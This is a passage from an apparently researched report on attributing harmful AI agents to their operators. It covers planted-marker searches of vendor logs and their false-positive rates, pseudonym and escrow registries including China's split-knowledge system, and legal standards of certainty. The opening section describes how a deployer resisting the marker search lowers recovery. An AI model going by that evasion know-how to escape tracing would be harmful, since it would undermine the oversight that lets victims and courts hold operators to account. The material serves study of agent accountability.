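| Setting | Markers required | Recovery | False positives | Milder test | Harder test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
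| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

The first three recovery rates are almost equal, but the evidence for the hacking figure is weaker. It comes from only 28 marked sessions, 27 of which matched, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. Chocron and colleagues disclose that they discarded marked pages on which the classifier found none of the planted properties, and that they chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing how each setting performed. Both choices probably make the results look somewhat better.

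In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones. A longer text gives the classifier more chances to find any property, planted or not. The team ran no length-matched controls, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the markers.

The conversation test has the most data, but all of it is synthetic. The same model wrote the conversations and inserted the markers, so the classifier may have learned that model's way of expressing each pattern. Real people might express the patterns differently, or use them more often by chance.

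The properties also don't seem to be independent. In the hacking test, the classifier reported an average of 6.3 of its 28 properties per unmarked session. If these occurred independently, only about 1% of unmarked sessions would contain four or more of a given set of five, but the measured rate was 3.6%. Correlated fields cause the same problem for match weights.

Chocron and colleagues argue that a deployer who resists the search makes the agent worse at its task, because meaning-based markers are part of the information the agent needs. Their results give this some support. In separate runs with six markers, the harder test reduced the share of hacking exercises the agent solved from 39% to 17%. But the team measured this drop at different settings from the recovery rates in the table, so nobody knows how much performance a deployer would lose by bringing recovery down to 19.2%. A fraudster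 who contacts thousands of people might accept a large drop in performance.

### Why one search yields a shortlist

Even a low false-positive rate can produce a long list of innocent sessions. Suppose 100,000 sessions are active during the time window and one of them is the right one. At a false-positive rate of 1.5%, the search returns about 1,500 innocent sessions, plus the right one if it is detected. At the web test's rate of 10.6%, the search returns about 10,600 innocent sessions.

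The strictest conversation setting the team reports requires six of nine markers. It recovers 79.0% of marked sessions, but its false-positive rate of 0.20% means it still flags about 200 innocent sessions. Any one flagged session has about a 0.4% chance of being the right one.

The authority can shorten the list by planting a new set of markers and keeping only the sessions that match again. If errors in different rounds are independent, the results would be:

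| Search among 100,000 sessions | Chance of finding the right one | Innocent sessions left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One round, 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1,500 |
| One round, 6 of 9 | 79% | 200 |
| Two rounds, 6 of 9 | 62% | 0.4 |
| Three rounds, 3 of 5 | 90% | 0.3 |

Two strict rounds remove nearly all the innocent sessions but miss the right one 38% of the time. Three rounds at the looser setting would remove more of the innocent sessions and miss the right one less often, if the authority can reach the agent three times.

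The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, though. A long conversation contains more properties than a short one, so it is more likely to match in every round. If one in ten of the 200 innocent sessions matched again, 20 would remain after two strict rounds, instead of the 0.4 expected if the errors were independent.

If the agent starts a new session between rounds, the vendor has to compare accounts instead of sessions. That works badly for large customers. An account with 1,000 sessions in each window has an 86% chance of at least one false match per round at the strict setting, so it would often appear on both lists.

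The authority gets more false matches when it doesn't know the vendor and has to ask several. If it asks ten vendors with 100,000 active sessions each, one strict round returns about 2,000 false matches.

One search for meaning-based markers therefore produces a shortlist. Chocron and colleagues likewise present the result as a ranked set of candidates for an abuse team to review. A long random string, by contrast, practically never occurs by chance, so it makes sense to try an exact string first and use meaning-based markers only if it fails.

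Reviewing a shortlist may also require someone to read innocent customers' conversations. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, only a small group of approved reviewers can read retained conversations with its most capable models, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. A vendor could apply the same rules to marker searches.

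### Who may request a search

Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept requests only from authorised parties with a legitimate reason, limit the number of requests, and keep records for auditors. They also want the vendor's abuse team or a legal process to review a match before anyone acts on it.

Existing procedures are designed for requesters who already know which account they are interested in. Under its policy for government requests, OpenAI (2025) discloses user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. The request must also identify the account unambiguously, which an authority with only a marker can't do.

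The number of such requests is growing but still small. From July to December 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for content and disclosed data from 84 accounts. In the next six months it received 146, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. A single search that returned 1,500 sessions, each from a different account, would involve about 18 times as many accounts as those 84.

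In the United States, it is unclear whether police could demand a marker search at all. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) discussed the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, which was limited to one user and based on prompts that a suspect had described to an undercover agent. The centre asked whether prosecutors would next seek "reverse prompt warrants", which would be used to identify who wrote a given prompt. The law professor Paul Ohm argues that the Stored Communications Act, which governs access to stored messages, probably doesn't authorise reverse searches (Stanford CIS, 2026).

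The closest precedent is *Chatrie v. United States*, which concerned phone location data. Police investigating a robbery had used a warrant to make Google identify phones that were within 150 metres of a credit union around the time of the crime. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that obtaining one suspect's location data in this way was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. The court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that the ruling may also affect warrants to identify everyone who searched for certain words online.

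Like the demand to Google, a search for meaning-based markers covers everyone active in a time window and returns many innocent people. A search for a random code sent to one agent is much narrower. Lawyers on a panel summarised by the law firm Perkins Coie thought courts might look more favourably on precisely tailored demands for AI chats than on broad keyword or location warrants. That would be another reason to prefer exact strings.

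The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a shop's abuse team that asks a vendor for help, so customers depend more on the vendor's own rules and on privacy law for protection.

Even without false matches, the search could be used for surveillance, because it can also find text that nobody planted. A government could submit a sentence from a banned pamphlet and ask whose agents had read it. EFF, a digital rights group, raises a similar objection to existing reverse searches, in which police have companies go through huge databases to generate leads. Chocron and colleagues' design keeps the content of unrelated sessions inside the vendor, but this wouldn't protect the people whose sessions matched.

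A vendor could reduce this risk by requiring the authority to register a hash of each marker with an outside witness before planting it. The vendor could then reject any marker that wasn't random or wasn't registered beforehand. It would still have to check that the authority had sent the marker only to the suspected agent, because a registered marker on a popular page would identify that page's readers.

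Keeping the request secret is another difficulty. The protocol assumes that the deployer doesn't learn about it, but OpenAI (2026) tells private litigants that it will notify users before disclosing their data, where this is legally possible and appropriate. A vendor could avoid the conflict by searching quietly and dealing with the account itself rather than disclosing data. If it handed over a shortlist of 200 sessions, it might have to notify all the innocent customers on the list as well as the suspect.

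### Logs that the vendor doesn't keep

Planting a marker can partly make up for short retention periods. Even if the vendor has already deleted its records of the original harm, an agent that is still running creates a new log entry when it reads the marker, with its own full retention period.

The search still requires the vendor to store what its customers' agents read, as OpenAI does by default for up to 30 days. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company doesn't normally retain API prompts and replies, but it requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. When a customer uses those models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's agent platform, the cloud provider keeps the retained data, so an authority might have to go to Amazon or Google instead.

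Both companies plan to let some business customers hold the logs themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that detecting sophisticated misuse requires storing data and comparing it across sessions and accounts. Under Anthropic's new system, customers can keep that data in their own cloud storage. The company's software analyses it automatically and sends any alerts to the customer.

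This arrangement would undermine a marker search because the deployer, who isn't supposed to know about the request, would control the log and receive any alert about a match. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, would send OpenAI a narrow safety signal without revealing the prompts or replies, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Such a signal could in principle indicate that a marker had been found. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether a lawsuit against the AI company could reach logs on a customer's servers.

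These arrangements are meant for established businesses, so a fraudster with a disposable email address is unlikely to get approval for one. But some of those businesses sell agents to other people. If Ana's agent came from one of them, the vendor might have no text to search.

The protocol can't trace self-hosted agents, but it covers agents that use an open-weight model hosted by another company. Including these hosts increases the number of vendors an authority may need to ask. Chocron and colleagues defend this scope by pointing out that serious attackers use hosted models too. For example, a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets.

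## Pseudonyms that can be opened by law

Investigators have to start a marker search from scratch for each new incident. Their job would be easier if Ana's agent carried one permanent identifier, because searching for it would bring up everything the agent did at every shop, bank and clinic. But those services, and anyone who buys or steals their data, could use the same identifier to follow Ana from one service to another.

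If Ana's agent uses the same identifier at fifty services and she gives her name to one of them, the other forty-nine can learn it by comparing records with that service.

### What an agent's traffic reveals

Flanagan gives examples of what an observer could learn that people use agents for, such as searching for affordable housing, managing an illness, working out whether they can afford to retire, or looking for a new contract without their current clients finding out. Trackers and data brokers already draw conclusions from web browsing, but an agent's requests may also show what its user wants, under what constraints, and which decisions the user is willing to delegate.

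Browsing data might show that someone visited several airline websites, while an agent's instructions might show that they need a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview their employer doesn't know about.

At present, the airline would see the search but usually not the reason for it. The risk grows if new protocols pass the user's intentions and delegated authority from service to service. Flanagan mainly worries that such information, or a shared identifier, would let services connect a person's activities in different parts of life. A label that only identifies a request as coming from an agent needn't have that effect.

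### A different name at every service

*Pairwise pseudonyms* are meant to keep agents traceable without a shared identifier. Hadfield and colleagues describe a design from their August 2026 workshop, which brought together 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. In Ana's case, it would work roughly like this:

1. Ana registers her agent with a third-party registry, which records the bakery as its principal.
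2. The agent gives each shop a different pseudonym.
3. Each shop decides how much to check. It can ignore identity, confirm that the pseudonym is registered, or ask for parts of the agent's profile, such as what the agent may buy.
4. If the agent causes harm, the registry can disclose the principal under due process of law.

The proposal doesn't prescribe a way to generate pseudonyms. One simple method uses a keyed hash:

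pseudonym = H(secret key, agent's registration number, name of the service)

Each shop can recognise the agent when it returns, but the shops can't match their pseudonyms without the registry's key.

This makes the registry essential for attribution across platforms. If the agent malfunctions and places unwanted orders at thirty shops, each shop sees one odd customer. Only the registry can link the thirty complaints to the same agent, and only if the shops send their complaints there. With several competing registries, a deployer could register one agent with each, and the registries would also have to compare records.

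Hadfield and colleagues liken the pseudonym to a licence plate, which means little by itself but can be traced to an owner through a registry. The comparison is imperfect, because a car shows the same plate everywhere, while an agent's pseudonym can differ between platforms. The comparison also leaves open who may look up the owner. The proposal would let counterparties and third parties trace an agent by sending requests to the registry "as necessary", but would release escrowed data only under due process. A shop with a complaint might therefore meet the standard for sending a request but not the one for obtaining the escrowed data.

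Pseudonyms also don't prevent ordinary record linkage. Ana's agent asked three shops about the same rare part number within a few minutes, so the shops could match those visits by comparing their logs, even in encoded form. An unusual detail in the profile could also link the visits, and one optional field describes what the agent is trying to achieve.

If shops contact the registry whenever an agent arrives, the registry could itself track which services each principal uses and when. A signed credential that shops can check without contacting the registry would avoid this, but shops might then learn of cancellations late, as they can with saved key directories.

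### Two agencies, each with half of the link

In an *identity escrow*, a third party holds the link between a pseudonym and a legal person and discloses it only under set conditions. If a single registry holds that link, one dishonest employee can reveal it.

China has built a national system that splits the link between an agent and a verified identity across two government agencies. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) calls the method *split-knowledge binding*. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, holds the verified identities. The State Information Center (SIC), which belongs to the country's economic planning agency, holds the links to agents.

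If Ana lived in China and used the system as a private person, she would register as follows:

1. SIC's app sends her to the ministry's identity service, which verifies who she is, partly by scanning her face.
2. The ministry confirms to SIC that she is a real person and supplies a reference number, but not her name. The number is always the same for Ana at SIC and would be different at any other organisation.
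3. Ana installs SIC's connector on her own computer and registers her agent's public key. SIC issues a credential stating that a verified person is behind the agent.
4. When the agent places an order, it uses the credential to produce a fresh proof. The shop checks the proof and keeps it.

Ana goes through the identity check once, but she has to link each new agent separately. A company's identity is checked against the national register of organisations instead.

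To trace an order, a legal authority first compels SIC to disclose the agent's reference number, then compels the ministry to say whose number it is. Even during the trace, neither agency sees both the order and the identity behind the number.

The reference number never reaches the shops. However, the agent also has a public address, similar to an email address, that is the same everywhere. Chinese shops could therefore match the agent's visits among themselves, which the workshop's design is intended to prevent:

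| Design | Can two shops match the agent by its identifier? | Who can look up its principal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One public identifier linked to a name | Yes | Anyone |
| Pairwise pseudonyms | No | The registry |
| China's split-knowledge design | Yes | An authority that compels both agencies |

The Chinese design helps investigators because thirty shops can discover by themselves that they are dealing with the same agent. The drawback is that the shops can also build a profile of it. He and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that books one household's appointments may reveal who owns it through its behaviour. That wouldn't automatically expose the owner's other agents, because the proofs don't contain the owner's personal identifier.

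### Whether the Chinese system has launched

He and colleagues wrote that the mechanisms were working in internal tests and that the public launch would come in the third quarter of 2026. There seems to be no public report of the launch. Their paper contains no measurements, so nobody outside the project knows how many agents it covers, how often a trace succeeds or how long a trace takes.

The paper lists questions for a later version to answer, including how much misuse the operators saw and how often authorities traced an agent. It warns that a low number of traces could mean either that the system deters misuse or that few people use it. Some figures may stay secret as government data, and outsiders can't reproduce the system. The first author runs a company that owns part of the joint venture operating the system, and the other authors work for public bodies involved in or connected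 with the venture.

Several other Chinese agent-identity projects did start in 2026, and it would be easy to confuse them with this one:

- In June, China announced a national standard for connecting agents, including "digital ID cards" for them, as reported by Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. By late July, more than 2,000 agents had received unique, traceable codes, according to 央视新闻's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster.
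- In September, Xiamen became the second city after Beijing to test an identity network for agents, according to 厦门日报's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026).
- In October, China's internet registry, which also issues the addresses in the split-knowledge system, launched a platform with Alibaba Cloud. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) describes a combination of domain names, certificates and a transparency log.
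- On 4 November, a conference in Wuzhen saw the release of a platform for registering agents and looking up their identities, 科技日报's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过* (2026) reported.

The reports on the codes, the city network and the two platforms don't mention dividing the link among agencies. They emphasise making agents recognisable across companies. Giving each agent a unique code does this, but it means giving up the protection of pairwise pseudonyms.

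### How much of an agent's activity leaves a trace

Opening a pseudonym is useful only if the shop has a record connecting it to the disputed action. He and colleagues describe four levels at which an identity system can create such records:

| Level | What the shop keeps | What an investigator gains | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No identity record | Nothing beyond ordinary logs | Harm may be untraceable |
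| Per session | One proof when the agent connects | Which agent opened the session | Actions within the session may be hard to attribute |
| Per call | A proof for each request | Which agent made each request | A detailed history of the agent's use of the shop |
| Per message | A signature on each message as well | Proof of what the agent sent | The most records and the most exposure for the user |

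Suppose Ana's agent connects to the third shop, makes twenty requests and orders forty motors in the last one. A per-session proof shows that her agent opened the connection, but not whether a helper took over halfway through. A per-call proof ties the order request to the agent's key. Like Errand's signature, it may not cover the quantity, but a signed message that includes the number forty would.

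Whether proofs are made per session or per call also affects how quickly a cancelled credential stops working. With per-session proofs, an agent could finish a long session after losing its credential, whereas the shop would reject its next request if each call needed a proof.

The Chinese system uses per-call proofs at services that require accountability, and other services can accept requests without them. Even a per-message signature wouldn't always identify the instance, because helpers that share their parent agent's connector also share its key, so their signatures can be traced only to the group.

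A shop can vary the level of proof it requires with the request. It could require none when an agent reads a product page, a per-call proof for a small order, and a signed message for an order of forty motors. Hadfield and colleagues favour varying requirements in this way, pointing out that people need ID to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

### Wallets and divided keys

Under the EU's digital identity rules, known as eIDAS 2.0, people can keep official credentials in a *wallet* on their own device. Ana could prove that she runs a registered business without revealing her home address. She decides what to disclose each time, and she deals with the shop without going through an escrow agency.

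This suits an honest buyer but gives an investigator little help with anyone else. If Ana refuses to disclose her name or disappears, the system has no built-in way to identify her. An agent that makes thousands of decisions also can't ask her to approve every disclosure. She could set rules in advance, but one careless rule might reveal her name to hundreds of shops.

He and colleagues also identify a weakness in current credential formats, which repeat the issuer's signature every time a person shows the same credential. EU law prohibits issuers from tracking credential use without permission, but an issuer that sees the signature again, perhaps because a shop passes it on, can recognise the user. Issuing many single-use credentials would stop shops from matching signatures among themselves, but the issuer could still recognise each one.

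A *cryptographic threshold scheme* keeps the escrow but divides the power to open it among n organisations. The link between pseudonym and person is encrypted, and each organisation holds a share of the key. Decrypting the link takes the shares of any k of them.

A straight line shows how this is possible. Suppose the secret is 7, and a line starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step. Three organisations receive the line's heights after one, two and three steps, which are 10, 13 and 16 respectively. Any two of them can work out the slope and follow the line back to 7. One organisation can't, because a line from any starting height could pass through its point. Requiring three organisations to cooperate takes a curve instead of a line, and real systems use very large numbers that wrap around. The organisations can also open a single record without assembling the whole key, which would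 open every other record too.

*Unlinkable and Decentralized Credential Management for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that generating keys across several parties took 8.35 seconds and issuing a credential took 9.7 milliseconds. Those times don't include how long organisations would take to review a court order and open an identity. He et al. expect the main difficulties to be replacing and recovering keys at national scale, and making sure enough organisations are available when a lawful request arrives.

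### Corrupt officials and stolen databases

Suppose each organisation has a 10% chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 10% chance of being unavailable when an investigator needs it. These rates are invented, and the calculation treats the organisations as independent.

| Who must cooperate | Chance that corrupt insiders can open a link | Chance that a lawful trace is blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
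| One registry | 10% | 10% |
| Two agencies, both needed | 1% | 19% |
| Any three of five key holders | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Splitting the link across two agencies protects well against one corrupt insider, but it lets either agency block a trace. The threshold scheme protects well against both problems.

The calculation is too optimistic if the corrupt official works for the authority that sends the orders. In the Chinese system, no technical control stops an improper order, so an official whose orders both agencies obey can get a name without corrupting anyone at either. A threshold scheme makes it mathematically impossible to open a pseudonym without enough key holders, but those holders could all be deceived by the same forged court order or answer to the same government. He and colleagues accept that a threshold scheme resists abuse better, but they chose the two-agency split because the ministry's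 identity service already worked that way and changing it was outside their remit.

With a wallet, there is no escrow for a corrupt official to open. The official would have to get the name from a shop that had received it, or recognise a credential through the issuer.

The designs also differ in what a thief would find:

| Stolen records | What they reveal |
| --- | --- |
| A single registry | Principals' names and their agents |
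| The Chinese ministry's half | Names and reference numbers, but no agents |
| SIC's half | Agents grouped by owner, but no names |
| A wallet issuer's records | Names, but not which agents or shops are involved |
| A threshold scheme's encrypted links | Nothing readable without enough key shares |

SIC's half is more sensitive than it looks because all of Ana's agents share one reference number. A thief who stole that half and recognised one agent as hers from its behaviour could identify the rest. Giving each agent its own reference number would prevent this but make it harder to cancel all of a person's agents at once.

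### Straw owners and requests from abroad

None of the three designs does much about a *straw owner*, someone paid or coerced to register agents for another person. The identity check is genuine and the trace works, but it leads to the wrong person. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified accounts, as has happened under other real-name rules. Straw ownership is fairly cheap under their system because an owner who passes the face scan once can link any number of agents. Repeating the scan for every agent would raise the price, as would a limit on agents per person, which SIC could enforce without knowing anyone's name.

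With a wallet, the straw owner can lend out the device or approve disclosures on request. A threshold scheme would reliably reveal the straw owner's name, but investigators would still have to follow payments or messages to find whoever gave the instructions.

If Ana's agent harms a shop abroad, that country's courts can't compel SIC or the Chinese ministry to trace it, and countries have no agreements yet to recognise each other's agent identities. He et al. argue that a country whose courts restrain the government shouldn't answer tracing requests from one whose courts don't, unless the request meets the answering country's legal standards. They predict that the agent economy will split between these two kinds of country, and propose future recognition agreements as a test.

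A wallet avoids the problem when Ana is willing, because she can show a credential directly to any foreign shop that trusts its issuer. If she refuses, the shop is no better off than a domestic shop would be. A threshold scheme could place its key holders in five countries and require three to agree. No government could then open a link by itself, but a legitimate request might have to satisfy three legal systems, and the vendor's 30-day log could expire in the meantime.

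### The dispute over escrow

Critics of escrow draw on decades of argument over government access to encrypted messages. Security researchers have warned that such access creates a valuable target for attackers, makes systems more complex and sets a precedent for further access. He and colleagues reply that two half-databases are a less valuable target than one complete database, and that their design adds no new cryptography. They concede that the design doesn't resolve the concern about precedent. Authorities might start by tracing serious criminals and later use the same power for minor infractions, civil disputes or routine surveillance.

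The details of the Chinese system give critics further grounds for objection. It doesn't notify people when an authority identifies them. SIC can also cut off all of a person's agents without learning who the person is, and the rules don't yet specify which agencies may request this or how to appeal. People whom the face scan fails to recognise can't register. The critics' case, as He and colleagues summarise it, is that the system offers "state legibility of the agent economy" with privacy only from businesses.

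Defenders of escrow see problems with both alternatives. If nobody can ever trace an agent, a defrauded customer has no one to sue. If every agent must show a name, as many commercial identity products assume, each platform can collect and exploit it. Banks and payment companies already have to identify their customers, so for many transactions the realistic alternative to escrow is wider disclosure rather than anonymity. Escrow keeps shops from learning names at all, even when users would click "accept" on anything. Opening a pseudonym also requires two separate orders, which leave records at two agencies.

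Defenders can fairly point out that registration is voluntary under current Chinese law. But He and colleagues acknowledge that the pressure to register will rise as more services require proof, and that a future law could make it compulsory.

Escrow has a drawback for victims too. A shop left with thirty-nine unwanted motors can't find out whose agent ordered them without starting a legal process, which might cost more than the motors. A registry could reduce this problem by forwarding the shop's complaint to Ana without revealing her name. Forwarding complaints this way would probably settle many disputes over mistaken orders.

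Much of the disagreement is over whether users have more reason to fear companies or the state. He and his colleagues recommend escrow where companies are the greater threat and wallets where the state is. They advise against escrow wherever courts can't restrain the tracing authority, however great the threat from companies. They don't say whether courts in China can do so, and consider the question outside their expertise.

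The rule is sensible, but it is hard to apply to a whole country. Ana mostly needs protection from shops that want to profile her, while a journalist in the same city may need protection from the police. A national system that requires escrow for everything doesn't give the journalist that protection. Requiring escrow only for actions such as large payments, and leaving reading and small purchases unregistered, would protect both of them better.

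Even limited escrow needs outside supervision, and the two-agency split makes that harder. SIC's log shows which agent's reference number it gave out, and the ministry's log shows which number it matched to a name. An auditor who combined the full logs could therefore link those agents to names. He et al. suggest publishing statistics on traces and having an independent body that could demand both logs under its own legal limits. This body could do some of the auditing without seeing any identities. If both agencies recorded the number of the court order behind each disclosure, the body could check those numbers against the court's own list. This would expose traces made without an order, but not orders that the court should have refused.

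## How certain an attribution must be

A court has to decide how strong the evidence against Ana's agent must be before it orders a registry to name her. A vendor has to make the same decision when a shop asks it to suspend her account. The evidence will rarely be conclusive, so the standard depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Setting the bar

Suppose p is the probability that the attribution is correct, W is the cost of acting against the wrong party, and M is the cost of failing to act against the right one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which means that

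p > W / (W + M)

If suspending the wrong instance does nine times as much harm as failing to suspend the right one, an attribution must be at least 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%, certain to justify suspension. A wrongful suspension also leaves the responsible instance running, but doing nothing would too, so this harm affects the threshold only if the suspension ends the search.

The table applies the rule to four actions. The costs are invented.

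| Action | Cost of a wrong action, if a missed one costs 1 | Bar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limiting an account's request rate for an hour | 0.25 | 20% |
| Awarding civil damages | 1 | 50% |
| Suspending an account | 9 | 90% |
| Convicting someone of a crime | 99 | 99% |

The 50% bar matches the usual civil standard of proof, under which a claimant wins if the claim is more likely true than not. If a court gets the case of the forty motors wrong, either Ana or the shop bears a loss the other should have borne, and the loss is about the same either way. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and they generally decline to express that as a number. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one escape, the bar would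 be about 91%.

In this case, suspension needs more certainty than damages because a wrongful suspension could stop the bakery's ordering for weeks, while a missed one might mean only a few more unwanted emails for a shop. If the agent is emptying strangers' bank accounts, a missed suspension could do more harm than a wrongful one, and the certainty required for suspension would drop to 10%.

In the earlier example, a session that matched the order on three ordinary fields had a 7% chance of being the right one, which is too low even for a rate limit. When a perfect imitator was possible, the probability couldn't exceed about 95%, which would be enough to suspend Ana's account but not to convict her.

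The vendor can also investigate further before deciding. Suppose a check costs 0.2 on the same scale and always gives the right answer. With the suspension costs above, checking has the lowest expected cost when p is between 20% and about 98%. This range is Fellegi and Sunter's review band, with limits set by costs. Real checks are fallible, which narrows the band, but it will often still include the 90% bar. A vendor that automatically suspends accounts at 91% is therefore probably acting too soon.

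The rule also depends on p being accurate. In the Italian household survey, the linkage program's probabilities implied that 2% of links were false, but the true figure was 16%. A vendor with a 90% threshold would therefore have trusted links that were right only 84% of the time.

### Matching voters across states

The Interstate Crosscheck Program shows how much harm a matching rule can do when officials ignore these consequences. US states shared their voter rolls with the programme, which listed registrations in different states that had the same first name, last name and date of birth. In 2013, it reported 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters" in the 15 states then taking part.

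Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) examined the programme's matches between Iowa and other states in *One Person, One Vote*. Of the 100,140 matched pairs in 2012, 34,900 had data showing whether the last four digits of the two Social Security numbers agreed. The digits agreed in 25,987 of these pairs, so about three-quarters of them were one person registered twice.

Being registered twice is usually innocent, because people move and their old registrations stay on the rolls. The table shows how those 25,987 pairs of registrations were used in the 2012 election.

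| Registration used to vote | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Both | 7 |
| Only the earlier one | 2,542 |
| Only the later one, or one with an unknown date | 9,430 |
| Neither | 14,008 |

Crosscheck recommended cancelling the earlier registration when the digits matched and the middle names were consistent. An Indiana law required local officials to cancel an Indiana registration if a newer one in another state had the same name and date of birth. But the earlier registration isn't always the abandoned one. Someone who registers in one state, moves away and later returns may get the old registration back with its original date. States also differ on whether the registration date refers to the first registration or the latest change.

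In these pairs, cancelling the earlier registration could have prevented seven double votes and impeded 2,542 legitimate ones, or about 363 for each double vote prevented. For 2014, the ratio is about 224. Goel and colleagues put the ratio at about 300. Under the decision rule, the 2012 purge would have been worthwhile only if a double vote did more than 363 times as much harm as an impeded legitimate vote, leaving aside any other benefit of tidier rolls. Iowa and its partner states may have had unusually few double votes, but even with ten times as many, the ratio would have been about 36.

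That calculation covers only pairs with matching digits. In another 8,913 pairs the digits differed, so the registrations almost certainly belonged to two people. Applying Indiana's rule to those pairs could have impeded up to 3,154 more votes. In 65% of all the pairs, at least one registration had no known digits, so officials often couldn't tell whether the digits matched.

A match can also be strong evidence for one conclusion and weak evidence for another. A pair in which both registrations show a vote is weak evidence of fraud. The digits were known for 1,483 such pairs and matched in only seven, so the chance that one person had voted twice was about 0.5%. Some of those seven may be clerical errors. In an audit of Philadelphia's records, 1% of the registrations with no vote in the poll book had one in the electronic file.

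A vendor could make the same mistake with accounts. A 75% probability that two accounts belong to one person is little evidence that the person has misused either one, and automatically closing the older account would mostly hurt ordinary customers.

### Internet addresses as evidence

An IP address, like a model vendor's log, often leads reliably to an account without showing who used it. US courts have faced this problem in thousands of copyright cases. Typically, a film company hires investigators to record the addresses from which people share its films. It then sues an unnamed "John Doe" and asks the court to let it get the subscriber's name from the internet provider.

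In *Digital Sin, Inc. v. John Does 1-176*, Nathan (2012) considered one such request for 176 addresses. The company's own lawyer estimated that 30% of the names would belong to people who hadn't shared the film, because the real offender was often a teenage son or a boyfriend. On that estimate, each subscriber had a 70% chance of being the right person, which is above the civil standard of proof. But judgments against all 176 would have held about 53 innocent people liable.

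In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales*, a film company traced an infringing IP address in Oregon to Thomas Gonzales, who ran an adult care home where residents and visitors shared the connection. The company's lawyer spoke to Gonzales by phone and concluded that he probably wasn't the infringer. The company sued him anyway, relying on his subscription and his failure to answer more than 400 notices, according to IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit finds no Copyright Infringement by Owner of Infringing IP Address* (2018).

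The appeals court ruled against the company in August 2018. It held that being the subscriber "solves only part of the puzzle", because several people and devices may use one address, and that a claimant must allege "something more". It also rejected the argument that Gonzales was liable for failing to police his connection, according to Justia's summary, *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzalez* (2018).

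Two years later, another appeals court let a company use an IP address to find out a subscriber's name. Investigators had recorded the company's films being shared from that address 22 times over about a year. A lower court had refused the request, partly because a relative or roommate might have been responsible. In *Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. John Doe*, Rao (2020) wrote for the appeals court that the subscriber was at least a plausible infringer, and that the company could seek the name before having to show more. The claim might then fail if the address turned out to belong to a coffee shop or a library.

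The two rulings are compatible. The company in the 2020 case sought the next piece of evidence, while the company suing Gonzales already had that evidence and had found that it pointed away from him. Disclosing a person's name to continue an investigation does less harm than holding that person liable, so it makes sense to require less certainty for disclosure. Both rulings concern what a claimant must allege at the start of a case, not what it must prove at trial.

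The subscriber is like the holder of a vendor account. Repeated sharing over a year suggests that someone with regular access to the connection was responsible, but it doesn't show which resident. Similarly, twenty bad orders from the bakery's account make a brief mix-up unlikely, but they don't show which of the six people with its key started the agent.

### Does legal force require a definite person?

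He et al. argue that a probable match isn't enough. They distinguish four kinds of accountability: observing what agents do, giving agents public reputations, preventing harmful actions, and tracing those actions to a legal person. Under their *ex-post attribution thesis*, only tracing carries legal force when an agent commits fraud, injures someone or breaks a contract. Even perfect observation of an anonymous agent doesn't identify a defendant. A bad reputation doesn't compensate the victim, and no preventive system stops every harmful action.

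The thesis requires that an action can be traced reliably to a person, but only through due process. The trace must also be "definite", meaning it leads to a specific person "rather than a probabilistic match".

A claimant who wants damages eventually needs a specific person to sue, and a probabilistic match can lead to that person. The vendor session containing the unusual delivery note pointed to Ana with a probability of 99.98%, and a civil court can accept a much lower probability. Uncertain evidence can also have legal effects before anyone knows a name. In the 2020 copyright case, an address linked to an unknown subscriber was enough to justify a subpoena.

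The Chinese identity system also relies on probability in some cases. He and colleagues acknowledge that when an agent causes harm without leaving a signed message or an identity proof, only conventional evidence can connect the agent to the harm. They also concede that even a person identified with certainty may not be the one responsible, as with a straw owner.

Suppose the evidence makes us 95% certain that a particular agent acted, 99% certain that the registry lists the right owner, and 90% certain that this owner controlled the agent. If these are independent, the probability that all three are true is about 85%. That would be enough for damages if nothing else were in dispute, but it is below the 90% required for suspension. The thesis is more convincing about where a lawsuit has to end than about how certain the evidence has to be.

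Much of the useful response to a harmful agent also happens outside court. He and his colleagues accept that these other kinds of accountability are valuable and that their own design weakens them. A shop that never learns who owns an agent can't recognise the same owner's next agent, so it can't ban repeat offenders on its own.

### When the deployer isn't at fault

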